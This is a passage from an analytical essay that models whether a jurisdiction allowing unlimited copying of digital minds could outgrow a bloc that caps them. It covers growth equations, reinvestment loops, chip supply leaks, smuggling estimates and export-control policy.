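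Cutting relocation has the same diminishing returns as cutting the starting share. If 0.1% moves each year instead of 1%, the haven takes 9.3 years to reach half of compute, and at 0.01% it takes 12.6. But timing matters a lot, because in the six-year case, just over half of the haven's compute when it reaches a majority comes from hardware that moved in the first year and that hardware's later growth. Export controls that start a year late miss the shipments that contribute most.

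Relocation can also produce a majority without any growth gap. If both sides grow equally fast and 1% of the bloc's population moves to the haven each year, the bloc's share halves in 69 years. To keep the haven below half indefinitely, the bloc's annual growth rate has to exceed the haven's by at least twice the relocation rate, or 2 percentage points here.

These figures assume μ is constant, but it probably wouldn't be. A tighter cap gives owners more reason to leave, so a bloc that lowers u may unintentionally raise μ.

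### What has to hold

The takeover times depend on four assumptions: the gap persists, nothing runs out, nobody intervenes, and the population keeps pace with compute.

If the growth gap varies, its running total determines how far the haven's share rises. *Predicting population genetic change in an autocorrelated random environment* applies this rule to competing strains whose advantage changes with their surroundings. A haven with 1% of compute needs a total of 4.6 to reach half, which takes 6.6 years at a gap of 0.7 per year. If that gap disappeared after four years, the haven's share would stay at 14%. Random good and bad years don't change the average path much, but they make the date the haven reaches half harder to predict, because the uncertainty accumulates over time.

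Forethought considers copied technology the best reason to doubt that one country could outgrow the rest, since countries that fall behind can adopt the leader's inventions. Copying technology would help the bloc keep up in compute, but it would not help under a level cap on minds, because the law limits the population and better technology doesn't raise that limit.

Shortages matter more for small havens. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital populations to grow exponentially or faster only "until limited by other constraints", and Hanson concedes that land and raw materials on Earth would eventually run out, though he thinks emulations would have enormous room to grow first. A haven confined to one small territory has much less room. Suppose its land and power supply let it grow at most a thousandfold relative to the bloc. If it started with 1% of compute, it could still reach 91%, but if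 it started with 0.01%, it would stop at 9%. Higher coverage can therefore keep such a haven from ever reaching a majority, though it would only slightly delay a haven that can grow without limit.

A shortage that slows both sides equally doesn't change the gap between their growth rates. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* notes that one type's advantage can stay constant while crowding slows total growth, but only if the faster type can also eventually sustain a larger population. A haven short of electricity would not meet that condition.

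Forethought deliberately sets military action aside. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a large enough head start in AI, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. In the model, an attack that destroyed 90% of the haven's hardware would set it back by 3.3 doublings, so at nine months per doubling the bloc would have to repeat the attack every two and a half years. By contrast, an embargo that reduced the growth gap would keep working as long as it lasted. Hanson expected conflict too, but thought the places that allowed ems would eventually win.

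The bloc might also give up the cap early. Bostrom points out that powers which foresee being outcompeted may drop their restraints before anyone has overtaken them. The cap could then fail while the haven was still tiny, because of a forecast like those in the first table.

Finally, the haven may not turn all its new compute into new minds, which Sandberg's equation for the average speed of uploads allows for. If hardware doubles every nine months and the haven uses part of that growth to double its minds' speed every eighteen months, its population doubles every eighteen months too. Under a level cap, the takeover then takes twice as long. A one-time change in speed or in the fraction of hardware used only shifts the starting odds.

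More efficient software has the opposite effect. If every nine months hardware doubled and the compute needed for each mind halved, the haven's population would double every four and a half months. The bloc would have the same software, but under a limit on the number of minds, it could use the freed compute only to run faster or larger ones. If the limit were on compute instead, the bloc could run more minds too, and the efficiency gain would not change the growth gap.

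## How copies pay for more copies

A haven can outgrow the bloc only if it has a way to pay for new hardware. The obvious way is a loop in which copies work, their earnings buy hardware, and the hardware runs more copies. Davidson (2021) explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that human economies once had a similar loop, in which more output led to more people, who produced more output in turn. That loop ended around 1880, when people began having fewer children as output rose. Since then, investors have been able to add machines but not the workers to run them, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. Digital workers would remove that limit, because investors could add workers by buying more hardware.

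### The lawyer's loan

Hanson illustrates the loop with an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. A lender offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if she expects the copy's life to be worth living, which depends on whether its wages will cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can start life owing the price of its own brain and body and repay the loan from its wages.

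The lawyer and the lender can keep financing new copies, but each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage. Copying stops when the wage reaches the lowest that any capable upload in the trade will accept. A few willing lawyers are enough to bring the wage down to that level, as long as they can't conspire to keep it up. In trades where no upload has any training, lenders can finance the training too, if the wage covers the cost.

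Hanson thinks copying might stop when no capable upload considers a copy worth making at the going wage, or it might continue until wages fall to subsistence, where a worker who spent any less would become too unproductive to cover even that lower spending. He expects copying to continue past the first limit because lenders will look for the people most likely to repay. Those are the people content with the least, and their copies will make up a growing share of the population. The same selection favours lineages that put their earnings into new copies and skills and spend little on frills.

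Hanson adds that population growth is limited by factory output and also by how fast people can arrange loans, learn new jobs and find employers. Most job learning comes from working beside colleagues, and the early colleagues will be humans working at human speed.

### The condition for growth

Hanson gives no formula, but the loop needs only a short one. Let v be what a unit of compute earns in a year after paying for power and upkeep, r the fraction of those earnings that goes into new hardware, and p the price of another unit. Each unit then buys

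b = r·v/p

new units a year. Hardware also breaks or becomes obsolete. If a fraction δ drops out each year, the haven's compute grows at the rate b − δ, and it grows only if r·v exceeds δ·p.

Suppose a unit earns $20,000 a year, the haven reinvests 80% of that, a new unit costs $50,000, and a fifth of the hardware wears out each year. Then b, the number of new units each existing unit funds per year, is 0.32, and compute grows at 12% a year, doubling in just under six years. Growth stops if the price of a unit rises to $80,000. At $200,000, four times the original price, b falls to 0.08 and the haven's compute shrinks at 12% a year.

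In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) apply almost the same equation to a whole economy. Each year, the number of AI workers grows by the output invested in them divided by the cost of one worker, minus the number that wear out. They estimate that cost at about $15,000, based on the price of an H100 and the common guess that a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second. At that cost, an economy that saved a fifth of its output would grow by more than 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, if wear-out were negligible. With wear-out of about 30% a year, it would have to save two-fifths of its output to grow that fast. If each worker needed ten times the compute, it would have to save all of it.

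Whether a haven growing 12% a year catches up with the bloc depends on how fast the bloc grows. If the bloc's hardware doubled every nine months, a haven that started with 2% of world compute would have less than 0.04% after five years. But if the bloc had fixed its digital population at 49 minds, a haven that started with 16 and grew 12% a year would overtake it in a little over nine years.

### What slows the loop

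The next table changes one thing at a time in the illustrative case.

| Change | Earnings per unit (v) | Price per unit (p) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $50,000 | 12% |
| The power bill rises by $5,000 a unit | $15,000 | $50,000 | 4% |
| Customers leave and 30% of the hardware stands idle | $14,000 | $50,000 | 2% |
| Competition halves earnings | $10,000 | $50,000 | −4% |
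| Each unit needs $30,000 of new power supply | $20,000 | $80,000 | 0% |

Falling wages are the most likely of these changes, because the loop causes them, but they don't necessarily stop it. Suppose lenders want a 10% annual return on a $50,000 unit that loses a fifth of its value each year. They will keep financing copies until each unit's earnings fall to $15,000 a year. If they reinvest all of those earnings in hardware, compute grows at 10% a year, the same as their rate of return. If they reinvest 80%, it grows at 4%. So once copies have driven wages down, the haven's growth depends on the return lenders will accept and the share of earnings they reinvest.

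Outside money can speed up growth for a while. If investors in the bloc matched every dollar the haven reinvested, b would double to 0.64 and growth would rise to 44%. But the investors would eventually want their money back, and the repayments would lower r.

A small haven would need foreign customers, because it has little use at home for millions of digital lawyers. Forethought expects that if the United States led the world in AI, most manufacturing would still happen abroad, where most of the factories and human workers are. For example, American AI systems would tell German workers how to build robots in German factories. A single AI company could charge monopoly prices for this advice, but if several competed, the German firms might keep most of the gains. A haven would be in a weaker position than the United States, because it would be competing with the bloc's own software to sell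 advice to the bloc's factories, and the bloc could tax its services or refuse them.

Electricity could slow the loop too. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that power generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, even in an investment boom with automated workers, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital.

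### How fast it could double

Hanson estimates that an economy of emulated workers could double in a month or less. He draws on economic theory: if factories can make workers as fast as they make machines, a shortage of one doesn't lower the returns on adding more of the other. In the formula, monthly doubling means that reinvested earnings cover the price of new hardware in about six weeks.

An early machine could quickly earn enough to pay for another. In an example of Binder's, a $30,000 robot working around the clock replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, and pays for itself in six weeks. But a robot earns that much only while it competes with humans, and somebody also has to expand the supply of the materials, power and buildings that robots need.

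Binder therefore estimates the growth of all industries together, using the US government's input-output tables for 2017. These record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Binder replaces the human workers with robots and chips and calculates how fast the whole system could expand if it reinvested everything it made. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer series, calls this the Von Neumann growth rate. At this rate, output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If people consumed half of the output, doubling would take 20 months.

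Forethought's estimate of about a year for physical capital to double is close to this. Forethought also thinks doubling in weeks is plausible at the limits of technology, whereas Binder assumes no new technology. Hanson's one-month doubling time is therefore easier to believe as a late stage than as a starting point. Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them.

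None of these estimates covers a small territory that sells computing. In Binder's economy, robots and chips are such a small part of output that a tenfold rise in their cost hardly changes the growth rate. A haven that earns its income by running copies spends most of its investment on chips, so a fourfold price rise can put it into decline. But a very small haven buys from a world market that it doesn't have to expand, so it could briefly grow faster than any whole economy.

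Most economists expect much slower growth. Davidson cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Their mean estimate was 2.1%, which means doubling every 33 years. Nobody had prompted them to consider advanced AI, though, and they rated their own expertise at six out of ten. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) discusses a more direct challenge from the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti. They do model automation, and find output only 4% higher by 2040 because of "weak links". When production needs many different tasks, the slowest ones limit total output, however cheap the others become.

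Binder replies that production could still grow a lot despite weak links. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people. Erdil and Besiroglu get a similar result from a model in which tasks are poor substitutes for each other. With 90% of tasks automated, output rises about thirtyfold if AI can do those tasks in almost unlimited quantity, which they doubt it could do soon. They estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers, so a haven with 2% of it would have had at most two million. They think there is about an even chance of widespread automation and explosive growth this century.

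This dispute is mainly about AI that can do human work, whether or not it has a mind. Caviola and Saad asked directly about digital minds. They had respondents assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Respondents then estimated how long after that all digital minds together would have the same welfare capacity (how much they could benefit or suffer) as various numbers of humans.

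| Humans matched | Median estimate | Implied doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | n/a |
| 1 million | 2 years | 5 weeks |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 4 months |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 6 months |

The doubling times are rough because they come from comparing medians. A few respondents expected far slower growth, and the mean for a trillion was about 500 years even without those who answered "never". The slowdown from weeks to months also makes sense if developers begin by switching over hardware they already own, which needs no reinvestment. A haven can do that only once, and after that its population can grow only with new chips or more efficient software.

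### Does the cap slow the bloc?

Hanson and Bostrom both assume that restraint reduces the restrained party's growth. A cap on digital minds has this effect only if those minds do something that other software can't.

Hanson's 1994 scenario assumes that artificial intelligence turns out to be very hard and that uploads arrive first, so a bloc that limits uploads also limits its digital workforce. Caviola and Saad's respondents mostly expected the opposite order. Their median estimate was a 27.5% chance that the first digital mind would come before AI that could match humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. One reason they gave was that "Subjective experience isn't required for economically valuable tasks." If so, a bloc could cap digital minds and give the work to mindless software, and its robots, factories and data centres could grow as fast as those of a haven without the cap.

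The cost of the cap depends on how good the substitute is. Suppose minds earn $20,000 per unit of compute. The haven starts with 2% of world compute and runs only minds, while the bloc may use at most 5% of its hardware for them. The other illustrative figures stay the same.

| What mindless software earns, compared with minds | Growth gap per year | Time until the haven holds half of world compute |
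|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | Never |
| 90% | 3 percentage points | 128 years |
| 50% | 15 percentage points | 26 years |
| Nothing | 30 percentage points | 13 years |

Binder argues that no country could hold out against automation for long, because "the permissive states collect the windfall" and a country that allowed robots would soon be vastly richer. This is a strong argument against a ban on robots, but a bloc that caps only digital minds can collect the same windfall.

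To cap only digital minds, a government would have to tell them from other software. One argument in the survey was that general intelligence requires emotions, which require experience, so any AI able to do all human work would be a digital mind. If that's right, the last row of the table fits the most demanding jobs best. If nobody can tell which systems have minds, a cautious government might cap them all and lose the output anyway.

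Good mindless software would also make it harder for a haven's copies to pay for more copies, because they couldn't charge more than the software they compete with. Some respondents expect digital minds to be expensive, which suggests that experience might take extra compute. If it did, copies would earn less per chip than software, and a haven owner who cared only about profit would switch to software too. The haven's compute might keep growing while its population stalled. For the population to keep growing, somebody would have to want minds for their own sake. Respondents mentioned people who think it good to create happy beings, and minds with a drive to replicate themselves. Owners with those motives could fill a haven, but they would need other earnings to fund it, and by Hanson's reasoning they would gradually fall behind owners who reinvested.

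### Humane values and growth

Bostrom's argument applies to anything that makes a life worth having but takes resources from growth. Carl Shulman disputed this kind of argument in a blog post about space colonisation, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). The post compares two civilisations that set out at about the same time. The Locusts care only about expanding. The Eudaimonians want to fill the stars with people leading happy lives, but they can expand at nearly full speed first and create those lives later.

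In the meantime, the Eudaimonians' probes only have to carry some extra instructions. Shulman supposes that these might slow a probe by a trillionth, which would put the Eudaimonians a hundredth of a light year behind after the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years. This handicap is too small to matter, because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach and so limits the length of the race. In an endless universe, it would eventually be decisive. Similarly, under the takeover formula, a haven that had 2% of compute and grew a tenth of a percentage point a year faster than its rivals would need almost 3,900 years to reach half of all compute.

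Bostrom is right if good lives take resources from growth every year, and Shulman is right if most of that resource use can be postponed. A cap on minds, combined with capable mindless software, is close to the Eudaimonian strategy. Even if the bloc's permitted minds used 5% of its compute to live in comfort and never did paid work, the growth gap in the example would be 1.6 percentage points, and the haven would need over 240 years to reach half of world compute.

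One reply to Shulman's post pointed out that the strategy "does require a lot of foresight and self-control". Another answered that it is easier to program patience into a probe than to find it in a human. A coalition of governments can't be programmed to be patient, and while it waited, it would have to accept that most digital minds might live in the haven under the haven's laws. But if the haven still had only 2% of world compute when the bloc lifted its cap, and both then used 80% of their hardware for minds, the haven's share of the population would fall back to 2%.

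## Where the haven's chips come from

A haven may be unable to buy chips even if its copies earn good wages. In Hanson's loop of lending and copying, new hardware is always for sale, but nearly all advanced chips come from factories in a handful of places. If the governments of those places have joined the cap, they can decide how many chips the haven gets. Higher earnings would help the haven outbid other buyers for the chips that leak out, but wouldn't increase the number that leak unless somebody let more through.

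### Imported chips do not multiply

Suppose that every AI chip comes from a factory in the covered bloc, and that a fixed share m of each year's output, called the supply leak rate, reaches the haven, legally or otherwise. Suppose also that chips wear out at the same rate on both sides. After enough years, almost every working chip in the world will have been made after the split began. If m is 2%, the haven will then have about 2% of the world's working chips, whatever share it had at the start.

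This happens quickly when production is growing. Let g be the bloc's growth rate and δ, as before, the yearly wear-out, and suppose for illustration that g + δ = 0.8. A haven that had stockpiled 10% of the world's compute before the cap took effect would have 5.8% after one year, 2.8% after three and 2.2% after five. If nothing leaked, it would have 1% after three years and 0.2% after five.

The earlier model of relocating hardware gave a much gloomier result because hardware in that model could multiply once it arrived. A chip in a haven without factories can earn money, but the haven can't use that money to buy more chips if nobody will sell them. The chips leaked in the first year then become a shrinking share of the total as new ones are produced, and a bloc that tightens its controls late loses much less than the earlier model suggests.

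Under some caps, though, holding down the haven's share of compute is not enough. If the bloc fixes the number of its minds, as in the earlier level-cap example, a haven that keeps receiving 2% of new chips will still end up with more minds than the bloc, because its hardware grows as fast as everyone else's. To prevent this, the bloc would have to limit the number of chips it lets out, not just the percentage.

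### What a domestic industry adds

Now let the haven make some chips of its own. Here b is the number of new units it can build each year for every unit it already has, as opposed to the number it can afford. Write C for the bloc's compute, H for the haven's and F for the yearly output of the bloc's factories. Then

dC/dt = (1 − m)·F − δ·C

dH/dt = m·F + b·H − δ·H

The bloc grows at the rate g, so the chips it keeps, (1 − m)·F, must equal (g + δ)·C. The haven's odds are R = H/C, and they change at the rate

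dR/dt = m/(1 − m) × (g + δ) − (g + δ − b)·R

The first term is the inflow of leaked chips. The second is the dilution that comes from the bloc's growth and from wear-out, less whatever the haven builds for itself. The odds stop changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at

R = m/(1 − m) × (g + δ)/(g + δ − b)

The table uses m = 2% and g + δ = 0.8. Its third column applies the 16-fold ratio of h to u from the earlier example.

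| New units built per existing unit per year (b) | Haven's final share of compute | Haven's final share of minds | Time to close half the gap to the final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 25% | 10 months |
| 0.4 | 4% | 40% | 1.7 years |
| 0.6 | 7.5% | 57% | 3.5 years |
| 0.76 | 29% | 87% | 17 years |
| 0.8 or more | No limit short of 100% | No limit short of 100% | n/a |

A haven that builds 0.4 units per unit per year has a substantial chip industry for its size, but this only doubles its odds. Most of the increase in its final share comes as b nears g + δ, where the share takes decades to reach its final level. When b is exactly 0.8, the odds have no ceiling but climb by only 0.016 a year, so a haven that starts with 2% needs 60 years to reach half of world compute, compared with 12 years at b = 1.

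Keeping b constant is harder than it looks, because the factories have to expand in step with the haven's stock. A plant with a fixed output contributes far less, because its share of world production shrinks as other production grows. If it made 2% of the world's AI compute this year, and world production grew 2.5-fold a year, its share would fall to 0.8% next year and 0.13% in three years.

### How much compute there is, and where

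The illustrative 0.8 is a little lower than the actual figure. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that rise, in the capacity to run AI agents, with a 2.6-fold rise in total computing capacity. A 2.6-fold rise is a continuous rate of 0.96, even before counting wear-out. The nine-month doubling time for new capacity means that it grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

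Fast growth protects the bloc. At 2.6-fold annual growth, a haven with 2% of world compute and no new chips would have 0.8% a year later and 0.3% the year after. Its share of the capacity to run agents would fall even faster, because its rivals would have newer chips. If the bloc's growth stopped and a fifth of its hardware wore out each year, a haven would need to build only 0.2 units a year per existing unit to escape any ceiling. A haven would therefore be more dangerous if the chip industry stagnated for a long time.

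Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on chip smuggling, puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, which implies a world stock of about 22 million. The American AI company xAI had about 660,000 at the time, so a haven with 3% of the world's compute would have about as much as one big AI company.

Most AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses a database of chip imports, last updated in November 2026, that combines customs records with domestic production figures. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. An earlier Epoch AI count, from May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters and China 15%. The two counts measure different things, so they don't show that China's share fell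 from 15% to 10%.

In both counts, countries other than the United States and China have little compute. If their combined share is 18% of the world's total, at most three of them can have 5% each, and few can have even 1%. Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputing, have "marginal roles" in AI clusters, according to the May 2025 count.

Malaysia probably has between 1% and 5% of the world's AI computing power. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Nvidia counted hardware equivalent to about 86,000 of its processors at sites run by Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. If most of those were recent models, they amounted to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 1% of the world total, and Megaspeed is only one operator.

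Another country could join that range by building one very large campus. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed plans for about 20 million H100-equivalents in the United Arab Emirates by 2030, 5 million in South Korea by 2028 and 1.1 million in India by 2027. These figures are rough conversions from announced power capacity, and some of the sites may never open. If the world's stock doubled every year from 22 million, the campuses would hold about 3%, 3% and 1% of it in the years they are due to be completed. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, each would hold about 1%.

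These places are examples of how large a 1% to 5% share is, not candidates for havens, and none is known to want unlimited copying of digital minds. A country's share of compute can also overstate its freedom to act. The Emirati firm G42 is to build the campus in the Emirates, but American companies are to help operate it, so American law would give the United States some control over what runs there. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A cap that bound those five companies everywhere would cover chips in many countries that hadn't signed it.

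### Who can make the chips

Chip production is far more concentrated than chip ownership. WireScreen's commercial briefing *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge AI chip production in 2025 at about 90%, all of it from TSMC. South Korea had about 6%, the United States 3% and China 1%. WireScreen sells data on Chinese companies and its figures are round, but production would still be highly concentrated unless they were badly wrong.

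Epoch AI tracks three critical components of AI chips: wafers that TSMC makes with its most advanced processes, packaging that joins several pieces of silicon (also from TSMC), and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. The most advanced factories depend on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines.

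To become independent, a haven would have to replace this whole supply chain, but a bloc could stop it by controlling a single component that has no substitute. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, which they think would be difficult for any country to cover. They also warn that a government may not control what its companies or territory contribute. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, but Vietnamese companies hold only one position.

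Taiwan's membership would therefore affect the supply leak rate more than almost anyone else's. If Taiwan stayed out and sold to any buyer, the haven could buy as many chips as it could afford, unless the Netherlands and the makers of memory and design software used their own positions in the supply chain to press for a limit.

China is the obvious test of whether a large economy can do without these suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. To put this in terms of b, suppose the world's stock grows 2.6-fold in 2026, from 22 million H100-equivalents to about 57 million. Even if Nvidia supplied the entire increase, Huawei would make fewer than 1.4 million. China had roughly 1.9 million at the start of the year,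 counting smuggled chips, so Huawei would add fewer than 0.8 units for each one already there, while China would need 1.6 to keep up with the world. Smaller Chinese chipmakers would close part of the gap, but a small haven would lack an industry like China's.

### How many chips leak

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the best available evidence of how many chips get past a rule that the main suppliers support, although they don't cap copying and China is not a haven in the sense used here.

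Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure blends two calculations. One starts with chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations allege diversions of about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nine-tenths of them in two cases, and prosecutors have yet to prove most of the allegations in court. Epoch AI discounts this total for chips that may never have reached China, then scales it up for undetected smuggling, which gives 530,000. It guesses that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but allows anything from 10% to 80%.

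The other calculation starts with the grey market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. It multiplies the likely number of dealers in 2024, 38 to 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, 200 or 12,000. After an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, the result is 700,000 chips.

Other estimates are similar. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security, put the figure for 2024 alone at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed from their method to count dealers.

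Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but seldom by a factor of six. At the prices implied by the largest indictment, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, over a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate.

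Dividing the smuggling estimates by a world stock of 22 million chips gives 3%, with a range from 1.3% to 7%. Since most of the world's chips are recent, the leak rate m was probably close to this or slightly higher. It also seems to have been fairly steady, since Epoch AI's central smuggling estimate tripled from 159,000 in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, while new capacity worldwide grew about 2.5-fold. The intervals are too wide to distinguish a constant leak rate from one that rose or fell by half, but the model assumes a leak that grows with production.

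A leak of about 3% of the world's AI compute did not let China catch up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that, excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of that compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had decreased over time. Smuggled chips bring the share to about 8%. China also had money, engineers, legal imports of weaker chips and its own factories, but it still didn't turn these into a growing share.

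A fixed quantity of leaked chips also soon becomes small relative to new production. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs, the processors it builds with Google, equivalent to about 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. One month of those shipments roughly equals the central estimate for all chips smuggled into China through 2025.

It is hard to say whether a copying cap would leak more or less than this. A small haven would have fewer buyers than China, and 2% of the chips added in 2026 would cost it over $12 billion at about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the price implied by the same indictment. But owners inside the bloc would have more reason to sell, because they would have chips they couldn't use for minds at home. Enforcement could also improve. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, describes growing interest among American policymakers in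 methods that let regulators verify where a chip is. A bloc that could do this reliably could measure m instead of inferring it from court cases.

### Renting chips abroad

Smuggling estimates leave out chips that never cross the border. A Chinese company could rent a data centre in another country and use its chips from home, which American export controls generally allowed until a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if the data centre using them provides "significant" compute to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion,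 with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop remote access from defeating the existing limits on physical shipments.

Renting matters less for a copying cap than for export controls. Export controls are meant to keep computing power away from certain users, so a rented chip is as much of a leak as a smuggled one. A copying cap limits what runs on a chip. If someone in the haven rents a machine in the bloc, the bloc's law still applies to that machine, and any mind running on it counts against the bloc's limit. The leak to worry about is people in the bloc renting machines in the haven to run copies they can't run at home. Their money would help the haven buy more chips, but the number of minds it could host would still depend on its hardware.

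The November rule is still a useful precedent, because it sets a condition on how a chip is used as well as where it goes. A covered bloc could sell chips to countries that hadn't joined, on condition that their data centres respected the cap. That would put more of the world's compute under the cap without more countries signing the treaty, as long as the bloc could check what the data centres were running, which a chip licence doesn't enable it to do.

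### How long independence would take

A haven that wants to escape the supply limit has to build its own chip industry. China's experience suggests that this would take a long time. The United States put Huawei on its list of restricted companies in 2019, and seven years later Huawei still makes less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines took about two decades to go from a development programme to high-volume chipmaking. Fifteen years would be an optimistic guess for a small territory that starts with no chip industry and can't buy the machines, and there is a serious chance it would never succeed.

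Advanced AI could shorten this. A haven with 2% of the 2025 stock would have about 440,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 440,000 engineers day and night at the common guess of one H100 per human-speed mind. They could design processors, simulate manufacturing steps and look for a way to make chips without ASML's machines. But the haven would also need clean rooms, pure chemicals, precision optics and months of trial runs for each process, most of which take time however many minds it has. Binder's estimate that an automated economy could double in about a year assumes that the economy already has hundreds of industries supplying one another, and a small haven under embargo would have few of them.

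The bloc would have the same AI, or better, and its chipmakers would use it to expand. In the model, this raises g, so the haven has to build more. Suppose the haven, with a 2% leak, waits fifteen years for its own industry and then builds one new unit of compute each year for every unit it already has. If g + δ stays at 0.8, the haven holds half of world compute 27 years after it started. If AI cuts the wait to five years, it reaches half after 17 years. But if AI also raises g + δ to 1.2, the haven never gets past 11%.

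## When growth is not exponential

The takeover formula assumes that a region's growth rate stays the same as it grows. On that assumption, any lasting advantage eventually gives even a tiny haven the majority. If the growth rate rises with size, a small haven with the same advantage may fall further behind every year. If the growth rate falls with size, the haven's starting share doesn't affect the eventual outcome.

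### One equation, three kinds of growth

A single equation covers all of these cases. Let Y be a region's compute or output, and let it grow according to

dY/dt = k·Y^(1+φ)

The left side is the amount the region adds per year. The constant k measures how well the region turns what it has into more, and depends on its laws, taxes and prices. The exponent φ (phi) sets how growth changes with size. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, k·Y^φ. If φ is 0, the rate is k at every size, which is exponential growth. If φ is 1, a region that doubles in size doubles its growth rate. If φ is −1, doubling in size halves the growth rate, so the region adds the same amount every year.

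The equation is easier to solve for Y^(−φ) than for Y. The rate of change of Y^(−φ) is −φ·Y^(−φ−1) times dY/dt, and putting in the growth equation leaves just −φ·k, which is constant. So for any φ other than 0, Y^(−φ) follows a straight line from its starting value:

Y^(−φ) = Y₀^(−φ) − φ·k·t

If φ is above 0, the right side falls to zero, and Y becomes infinite, at time

T = 1/(φ·k·Y₀^φ)

For example, a region that starts out growing 10% a year with φ = 1 doubles after 5 years, again 2.5 years later, and again 1.25 years after that. It would reach infinite size after ten years. No real economy can do that, so the equation must fail before then, but we can still use it to tell which of two regions pulls ahead.

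### The size a haven needs

The term k·Y₀^φ in the formula for T is the region's growth rate on the first day. If φ is above 0 and the same on both sides, whichever region grows faster on the first day therefore reaches infinity first, and its share approaches 100%. Write H and C for the starting sizes of the haven and the bloc, and k_h and k_c for their constants. The haven wins only if

H/C > (k_c/k_h)^(1/φ)

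The table turns this ratio into the share of world compute that the haven needs at the start.

| φ | Bloc's k equals the haven's | Bloc's k is 90% of the haven's | Half | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 45% | 20% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 37% | 3% | 0.001% |

As φ approaches 0, the haven needs less and less, as long as it has some advantage in k. When φ is exactly 0, there is no threshold, and a lasting advantage in growth rate is enough.

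A haven below the threshold quickly loses its share of compute. If it starts with 2% of compute, k is equal on both sides and φ = 1, the haven grows by only 2% while the bloc grows tenfold, and the haven's share falls to 0.2%.

If the cap cuts the bloc's k to a tenth of the haven's, a haven with 8% of compute still loses and one with 10% wins. But the winning haven stays far behind for most of the race. If it starts out growing 10% a year and the bloc 9%, it has 11% of world compute after five years and 17% after nine, and then reaches half in less than eleven months. Under exponential growth, the haven's odds give early warning of a takeover. Here, an official who extrapolated the odds from the first five years would conclude that a takeover was another 110 years away.

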